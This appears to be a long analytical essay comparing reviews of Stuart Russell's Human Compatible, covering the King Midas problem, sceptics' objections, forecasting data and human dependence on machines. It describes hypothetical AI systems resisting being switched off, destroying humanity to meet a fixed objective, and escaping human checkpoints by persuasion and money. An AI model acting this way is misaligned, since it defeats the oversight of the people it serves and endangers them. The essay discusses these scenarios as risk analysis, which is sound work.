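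But the mistake looks different, because Midas gets exactly what he thinks he wants, while Poole's owner merely forgets a detail. The obvious fix, telling the machine to stop at a thousand paperclips, fails because a machine told to make exactly that many could use up enormous resources checking and rechecking its count. Alexander considers a longer instruction that forbids killing people or interfering with the off switch, and says that a large part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* consists of examples of why such additions fail. Poole does draw the right general lesson, that nobody can specify a goal fully enough to rule out disaster.

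Poole calls the resulting disasters "catastrophic misunderstandings", but a misunderstanding is a failure of intelligence, which invites the objection that a truly intelligent machine would not misread its task. The Midas legend shows more clearly that perfect obedience can cause harm, since everything Midas touches turns to gold, exactly as he asked.

The paperclip example also loses the connection with existing machines. The King Midas problem applies to stupid machines as well as clever ones, so a reader can start with a social media feed and then consider more capable systems. Poole's machine is godlike from the start and has an absurd task, so a reader who finds the story silly has no smaller example to consider. Porchlight's reviewer instead used the algorithms that promote extreme views to get clicks, and added that Mark Zuckerberg surely never intended such results. This example is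 much easier to believe, but the harm it describes falls well short of extinction.

Keith's example is a machine that is told to save the planet and decides to delete the biggest risk to it, the human race. This improves on the paperclip example by showing that a noble objective can be as dangerous as a trivial one. It also sounds more like a film plot in which a machine passes judgement on humanity. Keith was struck most by the off switch. She had assumed that people could always use it to stop a machine, and had never considered that the machine might prevent them in order to achieve its objective. Hers is one of the few reviews that record a particular argument changing the reviewer's mind.

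AI and Faith's reviewer gets the King Midas problem only partly right. The reviewer tells the story well, with the king dying "in misery and starvation", and correctly connects it to the practice of giving machines fixed objectives. The reviewer then reads the legend as a warning that people lack the wisdom to use superpowers safely, and compares AI research to Adam and Eve's wish to be like God. Much of this fits Russell's view that designers overrate their ability to say what they want. But a modest and sensible person would have the same trouble writing a complete objective, because nobody can list everything they care about. Greater humility would help designers only if it led them to build a different kind of machine.

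### The cat and the change of mind

Thornhill retold the story of the robot that cooks the cat, which Conn had reported in 2016. In his version, a parent running late asks the robot minding the children to make a meal, and it serves "a feline fricassee".

The story is easy to understand because readers see at once what the robot's objective left out. The request is ordinary, the robot carries it out competently, and readers don't have to believe in superintelligence to follow it. But the only loss is one cat, and the family can return the robot. Thornhill describes the larger stakes separately, writing that failure to solve the control problem "could result in humanity's extinction" and that Russell fears it may take a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl to alert people. Thornhill doesn't explain how an accident like the one in the kitchen could lead to extinction.

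He also calls the robot a case of "thoughtless misuse", as opposed to deliberate abuse such as terrorists sending drones to kill everyone in a police uniform. The distinction is useful, but "misuse" puts too much blame on the parent, who asked for dinner as anyone would. Russell blames the people who built a machine that treats such a request as a complete statement of what the person wants.

Thornhill mentions Midas later in the column, when he discusses the difficulty of satisfying human preferences. He asks whose preferences should count, how to weigh the old against the young and the unborn, and what happens if people make "a dumb choice", as King Midas did, and later change their minds. This is a real problem, but it differs from Russell's, because Midas never wanted a golden daughter, even when he made his wish. A machine designed only to handle changes of mind could carry out the wish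 and wait for a new order, but by then the daughter would be gold. Russell instead wants the machine to ask before it acts.

Russell gave Thornhill an example that better connects the cat to extinction. He suggested thinking of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system with a fixed objective, profit, and said that it "has outwitted the rest of the human race". The industry is made of people, but it shows how a powerful system can pursue the goal it was set while others fail to correct it. The example is imperfect because governments can still tax carbon or change the law, whereas Russell fears a system that leaves people no such remedy. Thornhill compares carbon taxes to the more flexible objectives that computer scientists will have to design.

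To illustrate how Russell's own design should behave, Alexander imagines a machine that starts turning his dog into paperclips. When he shouts and lunges for the switch, the machine stays still and lets him turn it off.

The Bayesian Investor blogger used Midas to question whether anyone could build such a machine. It has to start with some guess about what people want, and it might naively predict that Midas will be happier if everything he touches turns to gold. As long as the machine treats this as a guess, it will correct it when he regrets the wish. But if the guess becomes the machine's objective, the machine has a reason to resist learning about his regret, and the King Midas problem recurs. The blogger didn't see how to teach a new machine the difference between a guess and an objective, since it would first need concepts as abstract as "human" and "preference".

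Alexander retells a numerical example from the book that shows a related difficulty. A robot gathers good evidence that its owner values a paperclip at 80 cents, but she values one that highly only at weekends, and at 12 cents on weekdays. If making a paperclip costs 50 cents, each one gains her 30 cents at the weekend and loses her 38 cents on a weekday. If the robot's designers never allowed for the possibility that the day matters, it will keep making paperclips on weekdays however much evidence it gathers, but if they allow for every possibility, it can't generalise from anything it sees. Russell acknowledges that there is "no working example" of a system that solves this kind of problem.

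The Bayesian Investor blogger was fairly convinced by Russell's argument that machines built to his rules would be relatively safe, but doubted that building them would be easy enough for them to compete with less safe designs. The blogger put the chance that the rules would prove a good solution at "something like" 5% or 10%, but still thought they deserved a fair amount of research.

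## The objections in Nature and Physics Today

The Bayesian Investor blogger accepted Russell's account of the danger but doubted his remedy. Two reviewers for science magazines had doubts about the danger itself. David Leslie, in *Nature*, was not convinced that the kind of machines Russell fears would ever arrive. Dihal, in *Physics Today*, thought too many people were already writing about such machines.

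### The machine that suffocates everyone

*Nature* ran Leslie's review under the headline "Raging robots, hapless humans: the AI dystopia". This account of the review is second-hand and based on a few quoted phrases. Leslie wrote that Russell "fails to convince" that a "second intelligent species" will ever arrive, a phrase Russell quotes from The Economist's review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He also objected to one of Russell's thought experiments, in which a machine assigned to make the oceans less acidic "asphyxiates humanity" to do it. Leslie "struggles to identify any intelligence" in such a machine.

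Mitchell made a similar case in her New York Times essay, three weeks after the newspaper ran one by Russell. She doubted that a machine could surpass the generality of human intelligence and still keep "the speed, precision, and programmability of a computer". She expected "common sense, values and social judgment" to restrain any truly intelligent machine. This account is also second-hand.

Mitchell (2021) made the argument at greater length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. The paper criticizes another of Russell's examples, in which a climate control system that must restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell wrote that Russell assumes a machine could be superintelligent and lack basic common sense. She cited research on embodied cognition, the theory that thinking depends on the body, the senses and the emotions as well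 as the brain. She argued that reasoning, desires and common sense form one closely connected system in people, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a "pure rationality" that works without the rest.

In steps, the objection goes roughly like this:

1. To overpower humanity, a machine would need general intelligence, the ability to reason about any subject, including people.
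2. General intelligence comes with common sense and values.
3. A machine with common sense and values would not suffocate people to repair the oceans.
4. Therefore a machine able to overpower humanity would not do so because of a badly stated goal.

The weak point in this objection is that "common sense" can mean either knowing what people value or caring about it. A machine that could outwit everyone would certainly have to know that people breathe oxygen, that they would object to losing it, and how they would try to save themselves. But this knowledge would not give it a reason to spare them.

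Russell uses this reply in his article on sceptical experts. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had claimed that any program clever enough to subvert human society to achieve its goals would understand the problems it was causing. Russell answers that the machine may well understand them, but if its objective leaves out something people value, its best plan may damage that thing, and the damage will be "none of its concern". He compares the machine to a self-driving car, which doesn't start refusing to visit addresses divisible by 17 when it becomes a better driver.

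Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Russell credits David Hume with refuting the opposite view in the 18th century, but the question is less settled than that suggests. According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer both hoped that skill in reasoning might lead to moral insight.

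Leslie could reply that a machine so blind to what matters doesn't deserve to be called intelligent. That may be a fair use of the word, but Russell calls a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its own objectives, and the ocean machine easily meets that definition. If "intelligence" has to include good values, the first step of the objection fails, because a machine could overpower people with only the ability to plan and act.

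The sceptics have a stronger case when they ask what engineers will actually manage to build. Russell points out that existing learning algorithms accept any reward signal, so for engineers the orthogonality thesis is "just a given". Mitchell could answer that in 2019 those algorithms had produced only narrow skills, and that general intelligence might need a different design in which goals and knowledge develop together. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. In living things, knowledge and values evolved together, since what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive. The paper therefore calls scenarios that completely separate the two "highly unrealistic". A machine that learned mostly from human writing might absorb some human values along with the facts.

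Even if a machine's values were closely tied to its intelligence, they could still differ from ours. Evolution gave organisms values that served their own survival and growth, and such values would be worrying in a machine that competed with us. Mitchell's list of the components of human intelligence includes "a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy", and a machine with those traits might resist being switched off more strongly than one whose only goal was to fetch coffee.

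The objection also does little to weaken the gorilla problem. Humans have common sense, emotions and social judgement, yet gorillas still depend on them for survival. Poole had made a similar point in the Spectator. The objection works better against the King Midas problem, because a machine that cared about people would at least hesitate before carrying out a disastrous instruction. Russell wants to build machines that hesitate in this way. His remedy assumes that they can learn what people want, but unlike Leslie and Mitchell, he thinks designers will have to make them care about it.

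Events since 2019 have weakened the sceptics' claims about what machines can do. In 2021 Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, along with walking down a crowded pavement. By the end of 2022, ChatGPT was holding conversations with the public. Progress in mathematics weakens her case less, because she had already said that hard mathematical problems are easier for machines than everyday tasks. This progress doesn't settle whether a very capable machine would care about people.

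### Switching it off, and other replies

Leslie and Mitchell were arguing against a book that had tried to answer its critics in advance. Some of the arguments that Russell rejects in chapter 6 are easy to refute. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Another is that machines have never killed millions of people and so never will.

Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, objected that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless someone built one in. Russell replied that the coffee robot has no such instinct but would still stop people from switching it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker trusted the "culture of safety" in advanced societies to remove any serious risk. Russell replied that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out what could go wrong, which is what he was doing.

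The most common reply Russell heard from AI researchers was that people could always switch the machine off. He compared this to trying to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, "just by putting stones on the right squares", because a superintelligent machine would have foreseen the attempt.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, discuss a more careful version of this reply, which holds that people will pass several checkpoints before any machine can threaten them. They can decline to build a superintelligence, keep control of its electricity and chips, refuse to automate the whole economy and keep it away from weapons. One group of sceptics added that the machine would want to preserve people because it would depend on them as people depend on plants for oxygen. Swoboda and colleagues doubt the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence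 exists, since it could earn money on the markets and persuade people to help it. The earlier checkpoints are more promising, and Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Russell objects that the economic benefits that make AI worth having also drive people to build ever more capable machines.

These replies seriously weaken the claim that nothing can go wrong. But Russell ends by complaining that the sceptics have not explained why superintelligent machines will "necessarily" remain under human control. Few predictions about technology could meet that standard, and a sceptic who says only that control is very likely hasn't conceded much. Russell asks those who think superintelligence impossible what evidence could show that no physical arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. This is a good answer to the claim of impossibility, but it doesn't establish how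 likely superintelligence is, and Leslie complained only that Russell had failed to convince him.

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) gives a reason for putting most of the burden on the sceptics. In *Big bang, low bar*, he argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. For a risk to the whole species, he suggests commercial aviation as a very crude standard. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in ten million flights. He wants anyone who dismisses the danger of AI to ask whether they are that sure.

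Price's principle invites the same objection as Poole's asteroid, that a bad enough catastrophe could justify almost any precaution. Price answers that serious researchers put the chance of an AI disaster far above one in ten million. His principle shows that the danger deserves attention but not how much, which was the question Dihal raised.

### How many people should study it

Dihal enjoyed the book. She found it "surprisingly funny" and called it one of the clearest explanations of AI for people without a degree in the subject. She wrote her doctorate on the communication of quantum physics (Cambridge Digital Humanities, *Dr Kanta Dihal*), which is perhaps why she opened with an anecdote about the press. At a World Economic Forum meeting, Russell guessed, strictly off the record, that superintelligence might arrive in his children's lifetime. Less than two hours later, the Daily Telegraph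 published the remark with pictures of Terminator robots.

Dihal thought that this sort of hyperbole made it hard for experts to discuss the dangers seriously. Yet she never told her readers what Russell thinks the dangers are. She referred to "the risk of superintelligence" without mentioning extinction or a permanent loss of control.

Dihal also confused two of Russell's definitions. She wrote that his definition of intelligence might cause "head-scratching", but then quoted his definition of a *beneficial* machine, one whose actions "can be expected to achieve our objectives". In Russell's terms, an intelligent machine achieves *its* objectives, and the danger the book describes is that these may differ from ours. Someone who knew the book only from Dihal's review could think that Russell considers intelligent machines helpful by definition, a view close to Leslie's.

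Her main complaint, which doesn't depend on this slip, was that too many authors were writing about superintelligence and too few about "more pressing issues such as algorithmic injustice". She thought Russell had successfully answered the people who dismiss superintelligence, and she praised his treatment of current problems in AI ethics. But she wished he had asked whether superintelligence deserved so much attention when existing AI was already a threat to privacy, safety and the climate. She concluded that a few brilliant people should study it, with the emphasis on "a few".

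To support this, she claimed that superintelligence arriving within the lifetime of today's children was a "significantly lower risk" than a climate catastrophe or a world war that left them "rubbing sticks together for fire", but she gave no figures for either risk.

A 2022 forecasting tournament allows a partial test. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were specialists, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The table shows median forecasts, combining the AI forecasts that Hadshar reports with the nuclear forecasts from the institute. The specialists judged the risk in their own field.

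| Outcome by 2100 | Nuclear, superforecasters | AI, superforecasters | Nuclear, specialists | AI, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 4% | 2.13% | 8% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 0.074% | 0.38% | 0.55% | 3% |

The superforecasters gave Dihal some support, since they thought a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as one caused by AI. The specialists thought an AI catastrophe more likely. Both groups thought AI at least five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Dihal's scenario has survivors but would probably kill much more than 10% of humanity, so the nuclear figures in the top row are too high for it.

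Her claim can also mean that superintelligence would be fairly safe even if it arrived. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 1% if AI that can replace human labour cheaply, or transform the world as deeply, arrives by 2070. Without that assumption, they put it at 0.225%. The AI specialists' estimate rose from 2% to 6% under the same assumption.

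Climate is harder to check because the published comparison has no separate figure for it. The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 9.05%. AI, nuclear weapons, disease and natural disasters account for about 8 points, which leaves roughly one point for everything else, including climate change. This estimate is very rough, since medians don't add up exactly and some of the figures come from a separate survey. The question also asked about deaths within five years, and a climate catastrophe could take much longer.

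The forecasts are too weak to refute or vindicate her. The specialists were not a random sample. A reader's comment beneath Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. But the superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that they gave a 2.3% chance to the gold-medal result that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. It also reports no link between accuracy on short-range questions and views about long-range risk, so the short-range results can't be used to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust.

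All these forecasts came after Dihal's review. She could reasonably have had a different impression in early 2020, but she presented a contested judgement as though it were obvious.

### Timing and money

Russell came closest to answering Dihal with his example of an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. He argued that when to start work depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the danger arrives. He was responding to Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell thought a better comparison was a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

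This is a good reply to "too soon", but it helps less with Dihal's question about priorities. Preventing a climate catastrophe also takes decades, so the same reasoning favours starting early on that. Deciding how many people should work on each problem also requires knowing how many already do and what one more person would achieve.

The tournament's participants had to make that sort of decision. Asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. Asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending on catastrophic risks, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear weapons and the second most to AI in their final answers. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded relative to its risk. A person can therefore agree with Dihal that another danger is greater and still want more people working on superintelligence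 than she wanted.

Her worry about attention has outlasted the argument over Russell's book. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was causing harm in the present. Mitchell combined both objections in a 2024 El País interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote. She said that she expected a superintelligence to care about human values, and that talk of existential threats drew attention from more important things. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, published in July 2025, the same month as the Olympiad result, also put present harms first and cited evidence that AI's improvement had slowed.

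Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from its present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about threats to humanity made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. In one experiment they also seemed to make present harms look less serious, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the effect fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests and did not recur in the next experiment. Participants in every group thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

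That is fairly good evidence that a newspaper review of *Human Compatible* would not make readers care less about biased software. It is little help in judging the effect on research money or careers, which can't go to two projects at once. Swoboda and colleagues find the distraction argument largely unsupported but accept that some trade-offs of this kind may exist. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

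Dihal's "a few" is close to the "couple of bright people" in the Scott Alexander line that Russell uses to end chapter 6. If Russell wanted no more than that, he and Dihal would have little to argue about, but as Hanson objected, Russell's proposal would require much more of the field. Russell's best defence of requiring so much is that fixed objectives already do harm on social media, so replacing them would help now. That change would do less for the algorithmic injustice Dihal had in mind, because Russell's machines learn what people want from how people behave, and that behaviour includes a long record of unfair decisions.

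## Times Higher Education and the Church Times on human dependence

John Gilbey and Mark Vernon reviewed the book within two weeks of each other in late 2019. Unlike Leslie, both accepted that machines could surpass people, but both ended their reviews worrying about what people might lose by relying on machines.

### Gilbey's middle ground

Gilbey, the computer science teacher, wrote for Times Higher Education on 12 December. He began with a Silicon Valley seminar ten years earlier, where an elderly professor and a billionaire entrepreneur talked about AI. He found the discussion "disquieting" because the speakers' assumptions were so far apart. By 2019, he wrote, private money was funding developments that could change human existence, and most people had little control over them.

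Gilbey described Russell's main question as whether people are building an intelligence that will support their ambitions, or one that will pursue "its own goals", "out-evolve us" and make human endeavour irrelevant. The phrase "its own goals" is slightly misleading because it makes the machine sound selfish. Under the standard model, people supply the goals, and the danger Russell describes is that the machine obediently pursues them.

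Gilbey called Russell's position "a well-argued middle ground". He thought that it would be unwise not to use AI for medical diagnosis, but that society should think harder about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The description fits Russell's views on those subjects but makes his proposal sound milder than it is. Russell says the field will have to "tear out and replace part of the foundations of artificial intelligence". He repeated the point in a June 2020 podcast interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, saying that "things are heading in the wrong direction" unless researchers start again in a different way.

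Gilbey's last paragraph is about the book's last chapter. He reported that Russell warns of an "endgame" in which humanity loses its autonomy to a global AI that people can no longer manage. Russell illustrates this with E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. Forster's characters live alone in underground rooms, where a vast Machine supplies their air, food, medicine and entertainment. They spend their time swapping second-hand ideas over a kind of video link. When the Machine starts to break down, nobody remembers how to repair it, and its failure kills everyone except the people already living on the surface.

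On a World Economic Forum podcast after his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, Russell explained how this might happen. Books can store the knowledge needed to run a civilisation but can't run it, so every generation has had to teach the next. He estimated that this had taken about a trillion person-years of teaching and learning in total. If machines ran everything, people would have much less reason to learn how it worked, and the knowledge could stop being passed on.

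Gilbey writes that the remedy is likely to be "cultural, rather than technical". This fairly describes Russell's view of dependence, though Russell sees some role for design. He told 80,000 Hours that a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie a person's shoelaces, as a parent does, because people don't want to become feeble in the long run. In *If We Succeed*, he doubted that this would be enough. Exertion is tiring, he wrote, so people might build machines that are a little more helpful than is good for them, and "this slope is very slippery indeed". Education and public debate might help people resist that temptation, but they wouldn't stop a machine from disabling its off switch, so Gilbey's readers needed to know that this remedy addressed only one of the book's dangers.

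### Would the rich build humble machines?

Vernon, the psychotherapist, had reviewed the book for the Church Times on 29 November. He agreed that machines more intelligent than people should worry us, "even if that is not likely to happen this century". That timeline is a little longer than Russell's own guess of about 80 years.

Vernon also understood that a machine doesn't need to be conscious to outwit people. Some professional philosophers missed this. Russell complained to 80,000 Hours that they had read the book, talked to him for an hour or two, and still reported that he feared machines would spontaneously become conscious.

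Vernon first questioned Russell's remedy, which he described as wanting machines to benefit people while exactly what this entails "remains unclear". He presumed that Russell thought this technically possible, but doubted that it was "humanly possible". He wrote that people find such uncertainty hard to live with, and that those with the resources to build AI are likely to have clearly specified goals in life.

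Russell's three principles, though, require only the machine to be uncertain about what people want. The owner in the hotel example may know exactly how much she would enjoy the hotel. If a billionaire told the machine that his one ambition was to build the world's tallest tower, it would treat this as strong evidence of what he wants, but would still check before knocking down a hospital to make room.

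Russell thinks that people are unsure of their own preferences. His example on the World Economic Forum podcast was durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting. He had never eaten it, so he couldn't say whether he would like a future of eating it every day. He can live comfortably with that uncertainty, as long as the machine doesn't treat his preference as known.

Vernon's argument works better as a prediction about what powerful people will choose to build. Russell has two replies. The first is that machines that learn preferences should sell well. The summary of the book that introduces the 80,000 Hours interview gives the example of an assistant that learns when its owner likes to hold meetings and can then arrange them by itself. The second, made in *If We Succeed*, is that one company's failure could damage its whole industry, so companies have a reason to accept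 strict standards.

Russell's account of social media gives less reason for confidence. He told the World Economic Forum that when an algorithm earns a company a lot of money, there is a lot of pressure not to change it. He admitted that outside researchers lack the data to prove how much harm these algorithms do. But the companies had a clearly specified goal, which is what Vernon expected of the people who would build AI.

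It also matters whose preferences the machine serves. A machine could be humble about its owner's wishes and still be ruthless towards everybody else. If it gave everyone's welfare equal weight, it might leave its owner and go to Somalia, where people need more help. The 80,000 Hours summary calls this the "Somalia problem" and raises the question of why anyone would buy such a machine. Vernon didn't raise this difficulty, but it strengthens his case. A rich buyer with one great ambition might happily let the machine ask questions about the details, but refuse to pay for one that gave strangers' ambitions the same weight as his own.

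Russell doesn't claim to have solved this. He is "less sanguine" about enforcing standards than about agreeing on them, since somebody who wanted to take over the world could leave the safeguards out. Vernon's argument is therefore a weak objection to the design, but a good reason to doubt that everyone will use it.

### Austen, Bach and decision-making

Vernon's second argument begins with his "real fear" that people who depend on machines will "forget what it means to be human". He blamed the cognitive science behind AI research, which he said tends to reduce intelligence to decision-making. He wrote that it is "simply blind" to the imaginative intelligence of Jane Austen, Freud or Bach, and that it does not address the spiritual intelligence behind the visions of Hildegard and Dante. In his view, this kind of intelligence requires "an awake consciousness" and a mind that takes part in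 life "in all its fullness".

He was right that the definition measures intelligence by success in achieving objectives. Russell says that perceiving, thinking, learning and inventing can all be understood by how they contribute to successful action. But the idea came mainly from outside cognitive science. In *If We Succeed*, Russell traces it from Aristotle through the mathematics of gambling to 20th-century economics, and says it won out over early attempts to imitate human thought.

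"Simply blind" is too harsh. Russell says that wisdom, wit, imagination and creativity may or may not be essential to an intelligent agent, and that AI is fascinating partly because it could help to settle the question. He still treats these qualities as possible means to an end, whereas Vernon values them for themselves. Russell's broad notion of preferences allows for valuing things this way, because a person can want to hear Bach for no further reason. His definition of intelligence isn't meant to specify what is worth wanting.

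Vernon and Russell disagree most sharply about consciousness. Vernon quotes Russell's remark that nobody in AI would know where to start on making a machine conscious. Vernon ends the sentence there, but in the book it continues, and Russell adds that "no behavior has consciousness as a prerequisite". Since writing a fugue is a behaviour, Russell's position implies that an unconscious machine could in principle write one as good as Bach's. Vernon would presumably answer that the machine still lacked Bach's intelligence.

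None of this makes superintelligence safer, and Vernon accepted that a machine with no inner life could still outsmart us. Leslie had made a related complaint about Russell's notion of intelligence, but used it to dispute the danger.

His argument is stronger as a warning about how people see themselves. If they come to think that intelligence is just good decision-making, and machines make better decisions, they may see little reason to cultivate anything else. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) similarly fears that people could lose skills such as critical thinking and social care, and argues that the biggest threat is "that humans will become more like machines".

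Vernon's last complaint is that Russell tells people they will need to become "good at being human" but says little about what that could involve. Russell more or less conceded this on the World Economic Forum podcast. Borrowing the phrase "the art of life" from the economist John Maynard Keynes, he said of teaching people to live well, "We know so little about that." He wanted far more research into how one person can improve another's life. He gave the example that parents pay a babysitter $5 an hour and a surgeon $5,000, because the surgeon knows how to mend a leg and the babysitter doesn't really know how to bring up a child. Russell was thinking mostly of jobs in which people look after one another. This at least partly answers Vernon, though it has little to do with Dante's visions.

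### Is dependence an existential risk?

| Question | Gilbey | Vernon |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reviewer state the existential-risk claim? | Yes, as a loss of autonomy to an AI people can't manage | Partly; machines may "outwit us", but he doesn't say what would follow |
| Does the reviewer assess it? | No | Hardly; he assesses the remedy |
| Does the reviewer accept it? | Seems to, as a risk worth preparing for | Accepts that superintelligence is a worry, probably for a later century |
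| Which worry comes last? | Lost autonomy | Forgetting what it means to be human |

Gilbey's last answer partly reflects the order of the book, since he was reporting Russell's final chapter, whereas Vernon chose his own ending. Vernon also republished the review on his website as *AI and forgetting being human*, a title that doesn't mention superintelligence.

Dependence arguably counts as an existential risk because the definition includes a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The definition doesn't require a hostile machine or a sudden takeover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how people could lose control through many small, sensible decisions. Each time they hand over a task, doing without the machine becomes slightly harder, so they hand over more.

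People might keep a working off switch and still be unable to use it. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, an organisation can have the legal right and the physical means to stop a system but no workable alternative to it. If the system ran the hospitals, the banks and the food supply, switching it off could itself be a catastrophe. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that people with weaker judgement would be worse at managing the dangerous technologies they had inherited, which could make other existential risks more likely.

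Dependence could also undermine Russell's remedy, which relies on people giving the machine good answers. The 80,000 Hours summary raises the question of how children who never need to do anything would become informed enough to work out what they want from AI. In the hotel example, the robot does better not to ask its owner if the owner's answers are wrong too often, so even a well-designed machine could have reason to stop consulting people who had lost the habit of thinking for themselves.

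The opposing case is that dependence is a separate problem that needs a different solution. The machines in this scenario do what people ask. They don't have to be very intelligent, since a driver can lose the ability to read a map by relying on satellite navigation. A reviewer who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can therefore still worry about dependence. In *If We Succeed*, Russell discusses it only after assuming, for the sake of argument, that researchers have overcome the technical obstacles. He treats it as a form of misuse and compares the people who become dependent to a race of "lotus eaters". But he also told 80,000 Hours that a future in which humanity had lost its purpose would be "another disaster", alongside nuclear war and climate change.

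Both arguments are right about some kinds of dependence. The best way to tell these kinds apart is the test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* of whether people could still take back in practice what they have handed over. Drivers can relearn how to read maps, and a hospital can keep backup systems and staff who know how to work without the machine, but Forster's characters can't do anything similar. When people can't reverse their dependence on the systems that keep them alive, they have permanently lost control, and that fits the definition.

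By that test, Gilbey was still writing about existential risk, because he described an AI that humanity could no longer manage. Vernon had moved to a different subject, because a society could keep enough engineers to run everything by hand and have nobody left who cared about Dante, or be full of people who loved Dante but would starve within weeks if the machines stopped.

Vernon's fear has a stronger version, which he didn't put forward. Russell worries that a machine built to satisfy people's preferences might gradually change those preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. He told the World Economic Forum that social media may already do something like this, and that users don't object because they believe their new opinions are right. If machines did the same to people's love of music or their religious life, people would lose control of part of their future without noticing,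 and a machine that consulted them would find them content.

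## Technology sites and Slate Star Codex on the path from present AI to superintelligence

Two online reviews also centre on recommendation systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products people see. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander published *Book Review* on his blog Slate Star Codex on 30 January 2020. The technology blog TechTalks ran its review on 16 March, and the news site The Next Web republished it on 27 March. Both reviewers used the faults of existing software to explain how a far more capable machine could become an existential risk. Alexander also thought Russell had exaggerated some of those faults, and he worried about the possible consequences.

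### Clicks at any cost

The TechTalks reviewer concedes that the warning is easy to dismiss because Stephen Hawking was not a computer scientist, Elon Musk is "well, Elon", and films about berserk robots mainly show how bad people are at predicting the future. The reviewer calls existing AI an "idiot savant" and says that nearly all the field's leading figures put human-level AI at least half a century away. One reader warned against relying on that estimate.

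The reviewer then illustrates what Russell thought was missing with the example of a robot learning to stand up. Engineers reward the robot for getting its head as far from the ground as possible, so a person has already decided that standing up is worth doing and worked out how to score it. Russell wants the robot to discover for itself that standing up is useful, because it can then walk, shake hands or see over a wall. He considers this the most important step towards human-level AI and thinks it could happen at any moment, if somebody puts existing ideas together in the right way.

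The next topics are three threats from the AI of the time: persuasion, autonomous weapons and unemployment. Persuasion includes deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos and recordings made with AI. The reviewer rightly says that dealing with these threats would not remove the need to discuss superintelligence, but that point doesn't connect the two subjects. Weapons and unemployment can't connect them, because in both cases the machines do what their owners want.

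The reviewer finds a better link near the end, in recommendation systems. These pursue clicks, screen time and purchases "regardless of the harm". The argument has four steps:

1. Designers give the system an objective, such as clicks, and the system treats it as complete.
2. The system never checks whether people would object, because nothing in its design allows for doubt about the objective.
3. The harm grows as the system gets better at its task.
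4. A superintelligent system with a single fixed goal "will eventually sacrifice the entire human race" to achieve it.

The first two steps describe Russell's standard model accurately. The third is often but not always true, since a system that predicts people's tastes better may recommend better films. Greater skill does more harm only where the objective differs from what people want.

The fourth step requires the power to sacrifice people, which no recommendation system has. The reviewer discussed power earlier, when describing how humans used their minds to take over the world, but doesn't mention it here. In writing "will eventually", the reviewer is also more certain than Russell, who says what could happen if people build such machines under the standard model. The reviewer is similarly confident about the remedy, saying that Russell's kind of machine "would never spin out of control",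 but then concedes that the recipe isn't perfect.

The review ends by quoting Russell's remark that the "stupidity and limited scope" of AI systems had protected people so far. This partly repairs the argument, because it makes the danger depend on the machine's power as well as its objective.

Russell himself often moved from present AI to superintelligence. In July 2019, three months before the book came out, the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Interview with Stuart Russell* asked him about the unintended consequences of recommendation algorithms and then about misspecified objectives in general. He warned that if AI research succeeds, people will need to know how to control the results, and "otherwise, we'll have a catastrophe."

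### A book that does not sound weird

Alexander had taken superintelligence seriously for years, and Russell quotes his blog in the book. In *Book Review*, Alexander compares *Human Compatible* with Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which he calls "unabashedly a weird book". It considers machines that put everyone into frozen storage because that doesn't count as killing them, and machines that turn the whole Earth into a computer.

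He says Russell somehow makes the same risk "not sound weird". The book still includes strange material, such as a prediction by the roboticist Hans Moravec that "unhuman superminds" will one day fill cyberspace, but Russell doesn't dwell on it. His usual example of a superintelligent machine is Robbie, a robot butler whose owner, Harriet, asks him to buy food or book appointments.

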